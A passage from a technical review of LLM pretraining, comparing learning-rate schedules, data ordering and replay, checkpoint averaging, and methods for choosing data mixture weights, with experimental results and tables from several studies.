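The last text has by far the largest effect with a constant rate, while text from the middle of the run contributes most with Microsoft's curve. This is only a rough guide to what the model retains, because later text teaches much of the same material again.

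*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures retention more directly. The researchers ran a finished model over its own training batches in their original order and plotted the loss. The lowest point marked the text the model had retained best. When the learning rate dropped in steps, that point could come well before the end of the run. They then trained several models, each with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run, and got the best result when the data was placed where the curve was lowest. The shape of the curve depends on how fast old updates fade, so a developer can predict it before training. They used the method to improve a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

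### Warmup-stable-decay and cosine schedules

The schedule that Hu and colleagues proposed for MiniCPM, now known as warmup-stable-decay, keeps the rate high until much later than a cosine curve does. NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The rate rose to its peak over 200 billion tokens, stayed there until 15 trillion, and fell to a hundredth of the peak over the final 5 trillion:

$$\eta = \eta_{\max}\left(1 - \sqrt{r}\right) + \eta_{\min}\sqrt{r}$$

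Here $r$ is the fraction of the decay completed. The next table compares this schedule with a hypothetical cosine curve that has the same peak and final rate. The rates are in millionths.

| Tokens so far | Warmup-stable-decay | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 250 | 214 |
| 10 trillion | 250 | 126 |
| 15 trillion (selected text begins) | 250 | 39 |
| 16.25 trillion | 126 | 23 |
| 17.5 trillion | 75 | 12 |
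| 18.75 trillion | 36 | 5 |
| 20 trillion | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Over the last 5 trillion tokens, the learning rate averages 85 with NVIDIA's schedule and 15 with the cosine curve, so the selected text has almost six times as much weight with NVIDIA's schedule. This comparison somewhat favors NVIDIA's schedule, because a rate that stays at its peak for most of the run often needs a lower peak. *IMU-1* (2026) reports training a small language model with the rate held at 55% of the peak used with a cosine curve. The same reduction would give the selected text about three times as much weight with NVIDIA's schedule as with the cosine curve.

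The two schedules perform about equally well on shuffled data. In the *IMU-1* tests, both reached a training loss of 3.125 when the decay took up the last 20% of the run. A 10% decay gave 3.234, worse than the 3.188 without decay, so some of these differences may be noise. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which tested another small model, also found almost the same final loss with three schedules.

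Its developers then raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of training. The average benchmark score rose to 38.1, the highest of their four runs, with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The same change made the model slightly worse with a cosine schedule. They suspect that the model needs time to adapt to the new text and that the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule is too low for this. Both models received the same extra curated text, so the amount cannot explain why only one improved.

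### Better order or more good text

In 2024, MiniCPM popularized training on high-quality data late in pretraining. Meta soon reported that annealing on selected data clearly helped its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model but barely helped the 405-billion-parameter one. These tests compare a model before and after it sees the selected text, so they don't show whether the same text would have helped as much earlier in training.

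NVIDIA has similar results from the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters. When NVIDIA added questions generated from Wikipedia to the last 100 billion tokens, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40% to 50%. Adding legal data to a 100-billion-token continuation of a 14.9-trillion-token run raised the average on a set of legal tasks from 65% to 75%. A small amount of late data can evidently make a big difference in a narrow field, but these experiments compared training with and without the data, so they don't show whether the timing mattered.

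Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, included the missing control. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in three ways. The first run weighted each source by its size. The second used weights chosen for quality and repetition, with the data in random order. The third used the same overall weights as the second but had a broad phase followed by a phase of selected text, so these two runs differed only in the order of the data.

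| Run | Average score | MMLU | GSM8K | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources weighted by size | 45.2 | 49.8 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| Chosen weights, random order | 51.1 | 56.5 | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Chosen weights, two phases | 52.9 | 56.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 |

Better weights raised the average by 6.0 points, and better order added 1.7, a little under a quarter of the total gain. Most of the benefit from order was in mathematics and a smaller part was in code, while the general knowledge score fell slightly.

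Feng and colleagues also varied the length of the second phase and got the best average when it took up 40% of the run. A longer second phase contains more selected text, so this test does not separate the effect of order from that of composition. They used the same two-phase design for a model with 25 billion parameters and for a 15-trillion-token run, but compared neither with a shuffled version. Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses this design, has seven times as many active parameters as the model in the controlled test and was trained on twenty times as many tokens.

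Meta's result is a reason to doubt that the gain stays the same at that size. Other researchers could test this without paying for a whole new run, because the Institute of Foundation Models has released checkpoints from every stage of K2-Horizon. They could start from a model already trained on trillions of tokens and compare different orders for the remaining data.

### Sorting documents by quality

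Some researchers divide the run into phases and also sort individual documents. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens in *Beyond Random Sampling*, using six measures of difficulty to arrange the text from easy to hard. Luo and colleagues describe the gains from earlier work of this kind as marginal and attribute this to the falling learning rate.

They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of filtered web text, sorted from worst to best by DCLM's quality classifier. With a constant learning rate, the sorted text gave a much lower validation loss than the same text in random order. As they lengthened the decay or lowered the final rate, the advantage shrank until it was negligible. The next table shows average scores on eight benchmarks. For the last row, they kept the rate constant and averaged the last six checkpoints.

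| Schedule | Random order | Worst to best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.1 | 49.7 | +0.6 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.6 | 50.3 | −0.2 |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.9 | 51.0 | +1.0 |

The cosine row doesn't fit the explanation well. A cosine curve lowers the learning rate throughout the run, so it should waste the most good text, yet sorting improved the benchmark score. The validation losses fit better, but they are biased because the held-out text came from the high-quality part of the same collection and so most resembled what the sorted runs saw last. The general idea is plausible, and the Index SLM experiment supports it, but benchmark differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

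The best final learning rate also changed with the order. It was about a third of the peak for sorted text and close to zero for shuffled text. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) obtained the same result for shuffled text on a larger scale. A straight-line decay to zero consistently beat other schedules, including the usual decay to a tenth of the peak. A 610-million-parameter model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the usual decay. The best final rate depends on the order because the benefit of small final steps depends on how good the final text is. A developer that tunes its schedule on shuffled data and then moves the best text to the end is therefore probably using too low a rate there.

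Luo and colleagues also tried a two-phase run, with ordinary web text first and better text second. Sorting only the second phase did not help. Sorting within both phases, with a constant rate and averaged checkpoints, raised the average score from 47.5 to 48.7. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from sorting the ordinary web text. Luo and colleagues suggest that showing the worst pages early gives the model time to forget them.

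### Forgetting and replay

Forgetting is more often a problem, so developers keep some of the earlier text in a new phase, a practice called replay. Tu and colleagues cite experiments in which training only on synthetic text made models invent more facts and lowered their scores on knowledge-heavy tests. If the amount of selected text is fixed, replay only spreads that text over more steps. Otherwise, each replayed page may take the place of a selected one.

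*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs testing whether data order changes the result. The main model had 630 million parameters and trained first on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. In one set of runs, that amount was 2.1 billion tokens, which could fill the last tenth of the second stage alone or the last fifth when mixed equally with replayed web text.

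When the learning rate fell linearly across all 21 billion tokens, replay lowered the loss on mathematics as well as on web text. Kotha and Liang had found the same effect earlier in 2026. With a constant learning rate, keeping all the mathematics together at the end instead gave the lowest loss on mathematics, but the loss on web text went up.

The learning rate schedule explains most of this. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, it averages 5% of its starting value over the last tenth of the stage and 10% over the last fifth. Spreading the mathematics over the last fifth instead of the last tenth therefore doubles the average rate at which the model learns from it. With a constant rate, starting sooner has no such benefit, and the model has longer to forget the mathematics it sees first.

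The experimenters then fixed the order of the data and varied when the learning rate began to decay. In all 19 sets of runs, it worked best to keep the rate at its peak when the mathematics was introduced and lower it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. This beat both a constant rate and a decay that started with the mathematics. The result also held for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, and for code instead of mathematics.

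They support these results with a simplified mathematical model in which the two kinds of text share some features but not others. With a constant learning rate, the best plan is to switch abruptly from web text to mathematics. If the learning rate decays strongly enough, the best plan includes a mixed stage in between, in which the share of mathematics gradually rises.

Developers don't yet follow this advice in large runs. NVIDIA began lowering the learning rate when it changed the mixture, and its square-root curve halved the rate within the first quarter of the new phase. The Institute of Foundation Models also lowered the rate steadily throughout the first stage of mid-training. According to the small experiments, NVIDIA's decay should have occupied only the last 0.5 to 2 trillion tokens of its 5-trillion-token phase. But those experiments used at most 21 billion tokens after the switch,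 and their measure of success was the loss on one subject. NVIDIA was also lowering the rate to stabilise the run.

### Averaging checkpoints

A developer can get some of the benefit of a falling learning rate without lowering it, by averaging the parameters of several checkpoints. For K2-Horizon's flagship, the Institute of Foundation Models averaged four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart. An update made before the first checkpoint is present in all four and counts in full, while one made between the first and second is present in three and counts for 75%. Updates in the next two intervals count for 50% and 25%. The average therefore resembles a model whose learning rate fell in three steps over the last 4,500 steps, or about 150 billion tokens. Because the actual learning rate was not lowered, the institute could continue training or average a different set of checkpoints.

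Averaging also reduces the influence of the last text, but only over a short stretch. Luo and colleagues found that averaging without decay scored slightly lower than decay on shuffled data (49.9 against 50.6) but higher on sorted data. They got their best results by combining sorted text, moderate decay and averaging, which scored about 1.6 points higher than ordinary decay on shuffled text.

NVIDIA averaged checkpoints even though it had lowered the learning rate almost to zero. It tried windows from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens and applied the averaging weights in forward, reversed and random order. It chose a 500-billion-token window because that version had a good balance of knowledge, mathematics and code.

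### Reasoning data in pretraining

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the practice of saving technical text for the end. It argues that developers should add reasoning data early and that later fine-tuning cannot make up for its absence. The researchers trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Questions with worked solutions made up 20% of the text throughout for three of the models, while the fourth, the baseline, had none. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on reasoning examples and also trained two of them with reinforcement learning.

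| Stage | No reasoning data in pretraining | Reasoning data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 26.6 | 35.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.9 | 56.7 |

The tests differ between stages, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the first two rows, the right-hand column shows the average score of the three models, and in the last row it shows the score of the strongest one. Akter and colleagues also doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with reasoning data in pretraining.

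This test put the baseline at a disadvantage in the amount of reasoning data as well as its timing. The other models had seen 200 billion tokens of reasoning data before fine-tuning began. Doubling the baseline's fine-tuning data added 4.8 million examples. These would have come to about 150 billion tokens even if every one had filled the 32,000-token limit, and worked solutions are usually much shorter.

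Part of the final gap may also come from a problem with the baseline. Its average score on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro fell from 47% before post-training to 39% after reinforcement learning, while the strongest model's average rose from 54% to 65%. The test formats changed, but more training on answering questions should not make a model worse at it. The baseline may never have learned to present its answers properly, which would make its reasoning look weaker than it was.

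The same study concludes that variety matters more than quality in pretraining, because a large, uneven dataset gave an average score of 64.1 and a small, carefully chosen one gave 55.0. Repetition could also explain the gap. The small dataset had only 1.2 million examples, so filling 200 billion tokens would take about 167,000 tokens per example, which means repeating each one many times. The large dataset held 336 billion tokens, so it did not need to repeat any.

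The experiment also does not compare early with late pretraining. Akter and colleagues spread the reasoning data evenly over the run and did not try putting the same 200 billion tokens in the last fifth. Their results are good evidence for including a lot of reasoning data before post-training, which a developer also does by adding it in mid-training, as the Institute of Foundation Models did.

### Early and late images

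Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports a direct test of when to add images during pretraining. The model, which Cursor later developed into Composer 2, processes both images and text. Developers often add images near the end of pretraining, in large amounts. The Kimi Team compared three starting points for the images, keeping the total amounts of images and text the same. Images made up 10% of the data when added from the start, 20% when added from the halfway point, and 50% when added after four fifths of the run.

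| Test | Images from the start | From halfway | In the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, with images | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Reasoning, with images | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Knowledge, text only | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Reasoning, text only | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Introducing images early gave the best results on five of the six tests and nearly tied for first on the other. Introducing them late also hurt the model's knowledge of text, even though it had read just as much text. The Kimi Team therefore kept the share of images constant throughout its main run of about 15 trillion tokens.

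The result is limited evidence against adding mathematics late in training. A model trained only on text has to learn how to use images, while a model that moves from web pages to textbooks can already process English. The share of images changed along with the timing, so some of the damage may have come from suddenly switching to data that was half images. If the learning rate was falling during these runs, the late images would also have produced the smallest updates, as the late mathematics did in the replay experiments.

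### What happens after post-training

Most of these studies judge the model at the end of pretraining, which may favour the wrong schedule. In *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Models that kept a constant learning rate after the warm-up consistently did better after fine-tuning than models whose rate was lowered, although lowering the rate is the standard way to improve pretraining results.

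The proposed explanation is that decaying the learning rate leads the model into a sharp minimum, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply. A constant rate leaves the model in a flatter region, so fine-tuning can change the parameters more without destroying what the model has learned.

Microsoft AI also got better results after reinforcement learning when it lowered the learning rate less in MAI-Base-1's broad phase. But mid-training then lowered the rate to 1 millionth, a two-hundredth of the peak, before reinforcement learning began, so the benefit must have survived a very low rate at the end. It may have come from the higher rate during the later part of the broad phase and the 3.4 trillion tokens of selected text that followed, rather than from the final rate.

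## How mixture weights are chosen

Developers want a mixture that makes the finished model useful, but taking every candidate mixture through post-training would require far too much compute. They therefore choose a measure of success that takes less compute to evaluate and use small experiments to search for the weights that do best on it. This works only if the best mixture in the small experiments is still the best, or close to it, in the full run.

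### Choosing the goal

A mixture can be best only for a stated goal. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI looked for the mixture that minimised a weighted sum of losses:

$$\text{Target} = 0.5\,L_{\text{coding}} + 0.175\,L_{\text{STEM}} + 0.175\,L_{\text{maths}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{general}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{multilingual}}$$

Each term is the average loss on one category of held-out text, measured relative to a fixed reference model. The company has nearly 40 such test sets. The coding sets include its own private code and people's coding sessions with earlier models. A vendor supplied worked solutions to advanced problems in science and mathematics. STEM in this formula excludes mathematics and coding.

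The choice of mixture can depend on how the loss categories are weighted. Suppose mixture A's loss is 4% below the reference model's on coding, 2% above it on general and multilingual text, and equal to it on STEM and mathematics. Mixture B's loss is 4% below the reference on STEM and mathematics and equal to it elsewhere. With Microsoft's weights, A scores 0.983 and B scores 0.986, so A wins because lower is better. With equal weights for all five categories, A scores 1.000 and B scores 0.984, so B wins.

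A mixture is Pareto-efficient if no other mixture improves one category without making another worse. Usually many mixtures meet this condition, and the developer can choose among them only by deciding which categories matter most. Microsoft AI illustrated this by training 183 models of three sizes on 61 mixtures of web pages, code and other text. Among the best models of each size, a lower loss on code came with a higher loss on web pages. Mixtures with a lot of the other text had higher losses on both than some alternatives, though neither test was meant to measure what models learn from that text.

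The formula assigns weights to tests rather than sources, so a source can receive a large share of the tokens because it lowers the loss on subjects other than its own. In Microsoft's small runs, for example, adding PDFs lowered the loss on graduate-level physics, while adding general web pages made little difference.

### Regression on small training runs

An early automatic method, Stanford CRFM's *DoReMi* (2023), uses no target tasks. It trains two models with 280 million parameters, one after the other. While the second model trains, the method compares its loss on each source with the first model's, and gives more weight to the sources where the second is furthest behind. The gap is large when the text is learnable but the second model has not learned it yet, and small when it has learned the text or the text is too noisy for both models. The resulting weights set the mixture for a model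 with 8 billion parameters.

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used many independent training runs instead of a single closely watched one. They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources, favouring the larger sources, and trained a separate 1-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each mixture. They then fitted a regression to predict a model's loss on general web pages from the 17 weights. The regression can predict the loss for a million new mixtures in under ten seconds of processor time. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and used the result to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens.

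The 512 small runs together used about 2% as much computation as that one larger run and a tenth as much as DoReMi, and the resulting mixture did at least as well as DoReMi's. Using 512 runs of 0.2 billion tokens each predicted the ranking better than using 128 runs of 0.8 billion.

The method assumes rank invariance, meaning that the order of mixtures from best to worst stays the same for larger models and longer runs. Liu and colleagues tested this on 64 models of the larger size, each trained on a different mixture. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.97, and the mixture they had chosen beat all 64.

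This was an easier problem than the one developers face, because random mixtures include many that are plainly bad and the target was a single loss on web text. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, developed *Olmix* for the institute's open Olmo 3 models. They repeated the test using the average loss on 52 tasks, including mathematics and code. Models with 1 million parameters reached a rank correlation of only 0.73 with 1-billion-parameter models, while those with 15 million or more exceeded 0.89. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reanalysed the *RegMix* runs and found that *RegMix*'s own figure is also less certain at the largest model size, because only 64 mixtures were compared there.

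Chen and colleagues also found that the number of small runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. Their method uses 30-million-parameter models and three runs for each source, plus three more, which comes to 75 runs for the 24 web topics in their main experiments. At six operations per parameter per token, these runs together take about 7% as much computation as the run they were guiding, which trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

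By the same rule, Marin's 200 pools of text would need 603 runs. According to Held, Marin used just over 1,000, and its regression predicts benchmark scores from the weights of all 200 pools. Marin has published the runs, so others can fit a different regression to the same results without training any models.

Developers also keep adding and revising datasets, and each change could mean repeating the search for mixture weights. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this work by keeping the proportions among the unchanged sources fixed and treating them as a single source in the new search. Over five updates, ending with 64 sources, this method needed 74% fewer small training runs than a full search each time, and kept 95% of the full search's improvement over a mixture that weights each source by its size.

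### Formulas for the effect of a mixture

A regression made of decision trees can predict well without showing why. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a simple formula instead. For a fixed model size and number of tokens, they found that the loss on test domain $i$ follows

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\left(\sum_j t_{ij} w_j\right)$$

$w_j$ is the weight of source $j$. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no change in the mixture can remove, and $k_i$ sets the size of the rest. Each $t_{ij}$ describes how source $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$, and a negative value means the source lowers it.

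Suppose a test of code has $c = 1.5$ and $k = 1$, with $t = -3$ for code and 0 for everything else. Raising the share of code from 10% to 30% lowers the loss from 2.24 to 1.91, and raising the share again to 50% lowers the loss to 1.72. The second increase reduces the loss by only about half as much as the first.

For any single test, the formula always predicts the best result from putting all the weight on the source with the lowest $t$. A balanced mixture can be best only when the goal combines several tests, because each test then has diminishing returns from its own best source. The result of a mixing law therefore depends heavily on how much weight the developer gives each test.

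Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages, fitted the formula to 24 of them and used it to predict the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for code and under 0.01 for books and web pages, compared with 0.88 and at least 0.10 for random guessing. In an experiment with five kinds of text, most kinds had little effect on one another, but training on dialogue improved performance on web text, and training on code and mathematics worsened performance on prose.

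To predict the results of a large run, they combined this formula with ordinary scaling laws. For each mixture, they trained several small models, extrapolated the losses to a longer run and then to a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to those extrapolated losses. They tested 20 mixtures of seven sources, using models of four sizes from 70 to 410 million parameters. They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using the mixture predicted to be best. The default mixture would have needed 48% more training steps to match its performance.

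This extrapolation assumes that each loss falls along a smooth curve as training continues. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) gives a counterexample. The loss on emails from the company Enron fell at first and then rose, and it crossed the loss on GitHub code after about 0.95 billion tokens. Methods that fitted smooth curves to the early part of the run then chose poor weights.

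Model size can also change the effect of a mixture. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of this to competition for capacity, because subjects share some basic skills but also need specialised ones, and a small model cannot learn all of them well. Models trained on mixtures chosen with a formula based on this idea had lower perplexity than those trained on mixtures from the exponential law, *RegMix* and two other methods in all four settings tested.

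### Short annealing tests of one source

A developer can also test a single source by briefly continuing training from a checkpoint of a longer run. The learning rate falls during the test, and the new source makes up a fixed share of the data. Meta used 30% in its tests for Llama 3. A second run from the same checkpoint, without the source, serves as the control. The difference in loss or benchmark scores between the two runs estimates the source's value.

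Annealing tests are short enough to run on a large model. A test of 50 billion tokens on a model the size of MAI-Base-1 would take about one six-hundredth of the computation of that model's main phase. Microsoft AI used such tests to set the weights within each category for mid-training. For the main phase, it judged sources by training new models from scratch on mixtures in which the source being judged made up half the text. Marin used annealing tests to choose the final mixture for an earlier 8-billion-parameter model.

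Annealing tests assume that a source tested alone will be worth as much in the full mixture. This assumption often fails when sources resemble each other. Two collections of school mathematics might each raise a score by three points alone, but by only three points when used together. A test with a source at 30% of the mixture is also weak evidence of its value at 3%, or of what happens when a longer run repeats it many times. Annealing tests are therefore better for deciding which sources to include than for setting their exact weights.

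### Merging models instead of training them

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, found a way to study sources together without training a new model for each mixture. Their method, DeMix, starts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens of general text. They trained seven copies of it further, each on 30 billion tokens, half of them general text and half from one candidate dataset. To imitate a mixture, they averaged the parameters of the seven copies, using the mixture's weights:

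$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

If a mixture has 60% of one dataset and 40% of another, each parameter of the merged model is 0.6 times its value in the copy trained on the first dataset plus 0.4 times its value in the copy trained on the second. Merging needs no training, and testing a merged model takes about as much compute as training on 13 million tokens. Li and colleagues tested a first group of merged models on general, coding and mathematics benchmarks, fitted a regression to the rankings, and used it to choose the next group. After three rounds, they averaged the mixtures with the best predicted ranks.

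Merging works if the parameter changes from each dataset roughly add up when a model trains on all of them. This approximation is reasonable while the changes are small, and the shared general text helps keep the copies close. When Li and colleagues left that text out, the rank correlation between merged and real models fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

The method was checked against 96 models actually trained on random mixtures, for 50 billion tokens each. The table compares the method with ordinary small training runs. The last column covers only the best quarter of the 96 mixtures.

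| Method | Training tokens for the search | Rank correlation, all mixtures | Rank correlation, best quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 runs of 2 billion tokens | 224 billion | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 112 runs of 12 billion tokens | 1,344 billion | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 112 merged models | 212 billion | 0.81 | 0.59 |

DeMix matched the accuracy of the longer runs with less than a sixth of the tokens. But the last column shows that even the best methods are much worse at ranking good mixtures than at telling good from bad, and a developer mostly chooses among good ones. The search also used over four times as many tokens as the 50-billion-token runs it was choosing a mixture for, so it would be worthwhile only if the same weights suited a much larger run.

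Li and colleagues then trained a model on each method's chosen mixture and compared it with the 96 reference models. DeMix's best mixture had an average rank of 24 across general, coding and mathematics tests. The best results for *RegMix* and a similar method, CLIMB, were 28.0 and 27.7, using about twice as many training tokens. This lead is not very secure, because DeMix's own result varied by about as much with the number of merged models. The average rank was 29.3 with 56 merged models, 24.0 with 224 and 27.7 with 448, and the average mathematics score ranged from 12% to 19%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, DeMix's best mixture ranked 27.7 and the best of the others 30.0.

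An elaborate search for mixture weights can do worse than no search. In the same comparison, equal weights for all datasets gave an average rank of 36.7, slightly better than the 38.0 of *RegMix* with runs of 2 billion tokens. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) tested nine simple and learned methods in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* and found that rules based only on token counts beat both manual and learned mixtures.

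DeMix also has a limit that these tests don't show. Each copy reads the same number of tokens from its dataset, so a merged model doesn't reflect the effects of repeating a small source that is heavily weighted in a long run. The parameter changes also have to stay small, so the method suits continued training and mid-training better than a run of 20 trillion tokens.

### A reversal at Microsoft

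All these methods assume that results from small or short runs carry over to large ones. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and the amount of data. Microsoft AI saw this happen in an earlier generation of its models.

To measure how much the pretraining mixture affects later reinforcement learning in coding and science, the company prepared two mixtures, using different search methods and different weights for its tests. One was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. After checks at intermediate scale, it trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the source weights. At six operations per active parameter per token, each run took about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. Together, the two runs took almost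 nine tenths as much computation as MAI-Base-1's main phase, which is why such direct comparisons are rare.

In models with 5 billion active parameters, the STEM-heavy mixture gave lower loss on held-out STEM text than the code-heavy mixture. In models with 23 billion, it led early, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it about halfway through training and finished with lower loss.

Microsoft AI suspects two sources of good scientific text, which contained more near-duplicates and less variety than its other data. They made up 11.8% of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other, or about 2.4 trillion and 0.06 trillion tokens in runs of 20 trillion. The experiments on repeated text make this explanation plausible, since the harm from repetition grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. Near-duplicates add to that harm because the model sees similar material more often than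 the count of unique tokens indicates.

The two runs don't prove that the two suspect sources caused the STEM-heavy mixture to lose its lead, because the mixtures differed in many other weights. The second model was also trained on more code, which may help with scientific reasoning only in a large model or after long training. Microsoft could separate the two explanations by training another model on the STEM-heavy mixture with other scientific text in place of the two sources. If the mixture then kept its lead to the end of training, the original sources caused the earlier loss.

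Another test would take less compute: apply data-limited subsampling to the 5-billion-parameter models, so that they repeat the two sources as often as the large model did. If the STEM-heavy mixture also lost at this size, repetition alone could explain the reversal. If it still won, the explanation would have to include model size or something else that changes in a longer run.

### A predicted reversal for K2-Horizon

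The Institute of Foundation Models chose the mixture for K2-Horizon based on a reversal that it predicted but did not observe. It compared three mixtures of the same sources. The table gives the composition of each mixture in percent. Instruction data are questions and tasks with responses, and "behaviours" are synthetic texts that show planning, explanation or reasoning.

| Category | Web-heavy | Instruction-heavy | Maths-heavy |
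|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 36.8 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Instruction data | 4.1 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 12.7 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| Behaviours | 16.4 | 19.0 | 12.5 |
| Code | 13.4 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Code reasoning | 11.6 | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| Multilingual | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The institute aimed for the highest average score on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code. For each mixture, it trained 33 models of 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 59 billion tokens. It then measured their losses on several kinds of held-out text and fitted a scaling law for each kind to predict the losses of larger models trained on 20 trillion tokens.

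A second set of formulas converted those losses into benchmark scores. The institute fitted these formulas to earlier experiments that used other mixtures and models of up to 7 billion parameters. One input was a model's loss on its own answers to the benchmark's questions, which takes little compute to measure and indicates the model's confidence in those answers.

| Mixture | 1.5 billion parameters, measured | 3.6 billion, predicted | 7.0 billion, predicted | 31.2 billion, predicted |
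|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |
| Lead of the web-heavy mixture | −3.9 | +2.2 | +2.3 | +2.3 |

The instruction-heavy mixture led at every checkpoint of the measured runs, so its lead at the end was not a chance result. At 31.2 billion parameters, however, the predictions put the web-heavy mixture first on 11 of the 13 benchmarks and the maths-heavy mixture first on the other two, both in mathematics. The maths-heavy mixture's predicted average of 56.7 was 0.7 below that of the web-heavy mixture. The institute chose the web-heavy mixture.

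The paper attributes the reversal to instruction and mathematics data helping quickly but soon adding little, while broad web text becomes more useful as models grow. The predictions support the first claim better than the second. They already show the reversal at 3.6 billion parameters, only 2.4 times the size of the measured models, and the lead hardly changes between that size and 31.2 billion. If the reversal is real, it comes mostly from the much longer training.

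*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) does find an effect of size, with the best share of knowledge-rich text rising as models grow and the best shares of mathematics and code falling. This agrees with K2-Horizon's shift towards web text but doesn't help explain Microsoft's reversal, where the mixture with more code performed better in the larger model.

The institute's prediction also depends on a long extrapolation. The largest target has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fits, and 340 times as many tokens. The small runs used 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, while at 20 trillion tokens the largest target gets about 640 per parameter and the smallest gets over 5,500. A slight error in the slope of a scaling law could easily change a two-point difference. The institute never trained a full-scale model on either of the rejected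 mixtures, so nobody has observed the reversal.

Repetition is a reason to think the web-heavy mixture was still the right choice. The institute lists roughly 0.7 trillion tokens of instruction data. Over a run of 20 trillion tokens, the instruction-heavy mixture would use 2.6 trillion instruction tokens, or between three and four passes through that data, while the web-heavy mixture would use 0.8 trillion, or just over one pass. The small runs were too short to repeat the instruction data, so the scaling laws fitted to them don't account for any harm from repetition.

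Part of the instruction-heavy mixture's measured lead may also have come from format. Training on many questions with answers teaches a small model how to format benchmark answers, so it may outscore a model that learned the same facts mostly from web pages. K2-Horizon's mid-training added instruction data anyway, so an early advantage in format would probably have disappeared. Putting small models trained on each of the three mixtures through the same mid-training would show how much of the lead remains.

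The institute could also test the predicted reversal directly by training two models with 1.5 billion parameters for 2 trillion tokens each, one on the web-heavy mixture and one on the instruction-heavy mixture. This would take less than 2% of the computation of the flagship's broad phase. The scaling laws predict the loss at every point in those runs, including any point where the web-heavy mixture should start to have the lower loss.

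The finished K2-Horizon models are only a partial check on the predictions. A score close to the predicted 57.4 for the 32-billion-parameter model before mid-training would support the formulas but not the ranking of mixtures, because no model of that size was trained on another mixture. The final mixture also shifted about four percentage points from web text to multilingual text and mathematics.

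### Guarding against reversals

Microsoft AI now judges a mixture by how its advantage changes with scale. It trains a series of models of increasing size, called a scaling ladder, with the same number of tokens per active parameter. It then fits a curve to the losses of models trained on its standard mixture and uses the curve to calculate how much compute the standard mixture would need to match each model trained on a new mixture. A result of 1.3 means the standard mixture would need 30% more compute. If the figure fell from 1.3 to 1.2 and then 1.1 as the models grew, the new mixture would probably have no advantage left in the full run, even though it did better at every smaller size.

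To keep the search manageable, the company sorted its hundreds of datasets into about ten categories and alternated between local and global searches. A local search varies the weights of datasets within one category, such as code files and proposed code changes, and keeps everything else fixed. A global search varies the weights of whole categories and keeps the proportions within each one fixed. The searches used several thousand models with 760 million to 4 billion active parameters.

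The limit on repetition also restricts the search. If a developer allows at most $k$ passes through a source with $U_i$ unique tokens in a run of $D$ tokens, its weight has to satisfy

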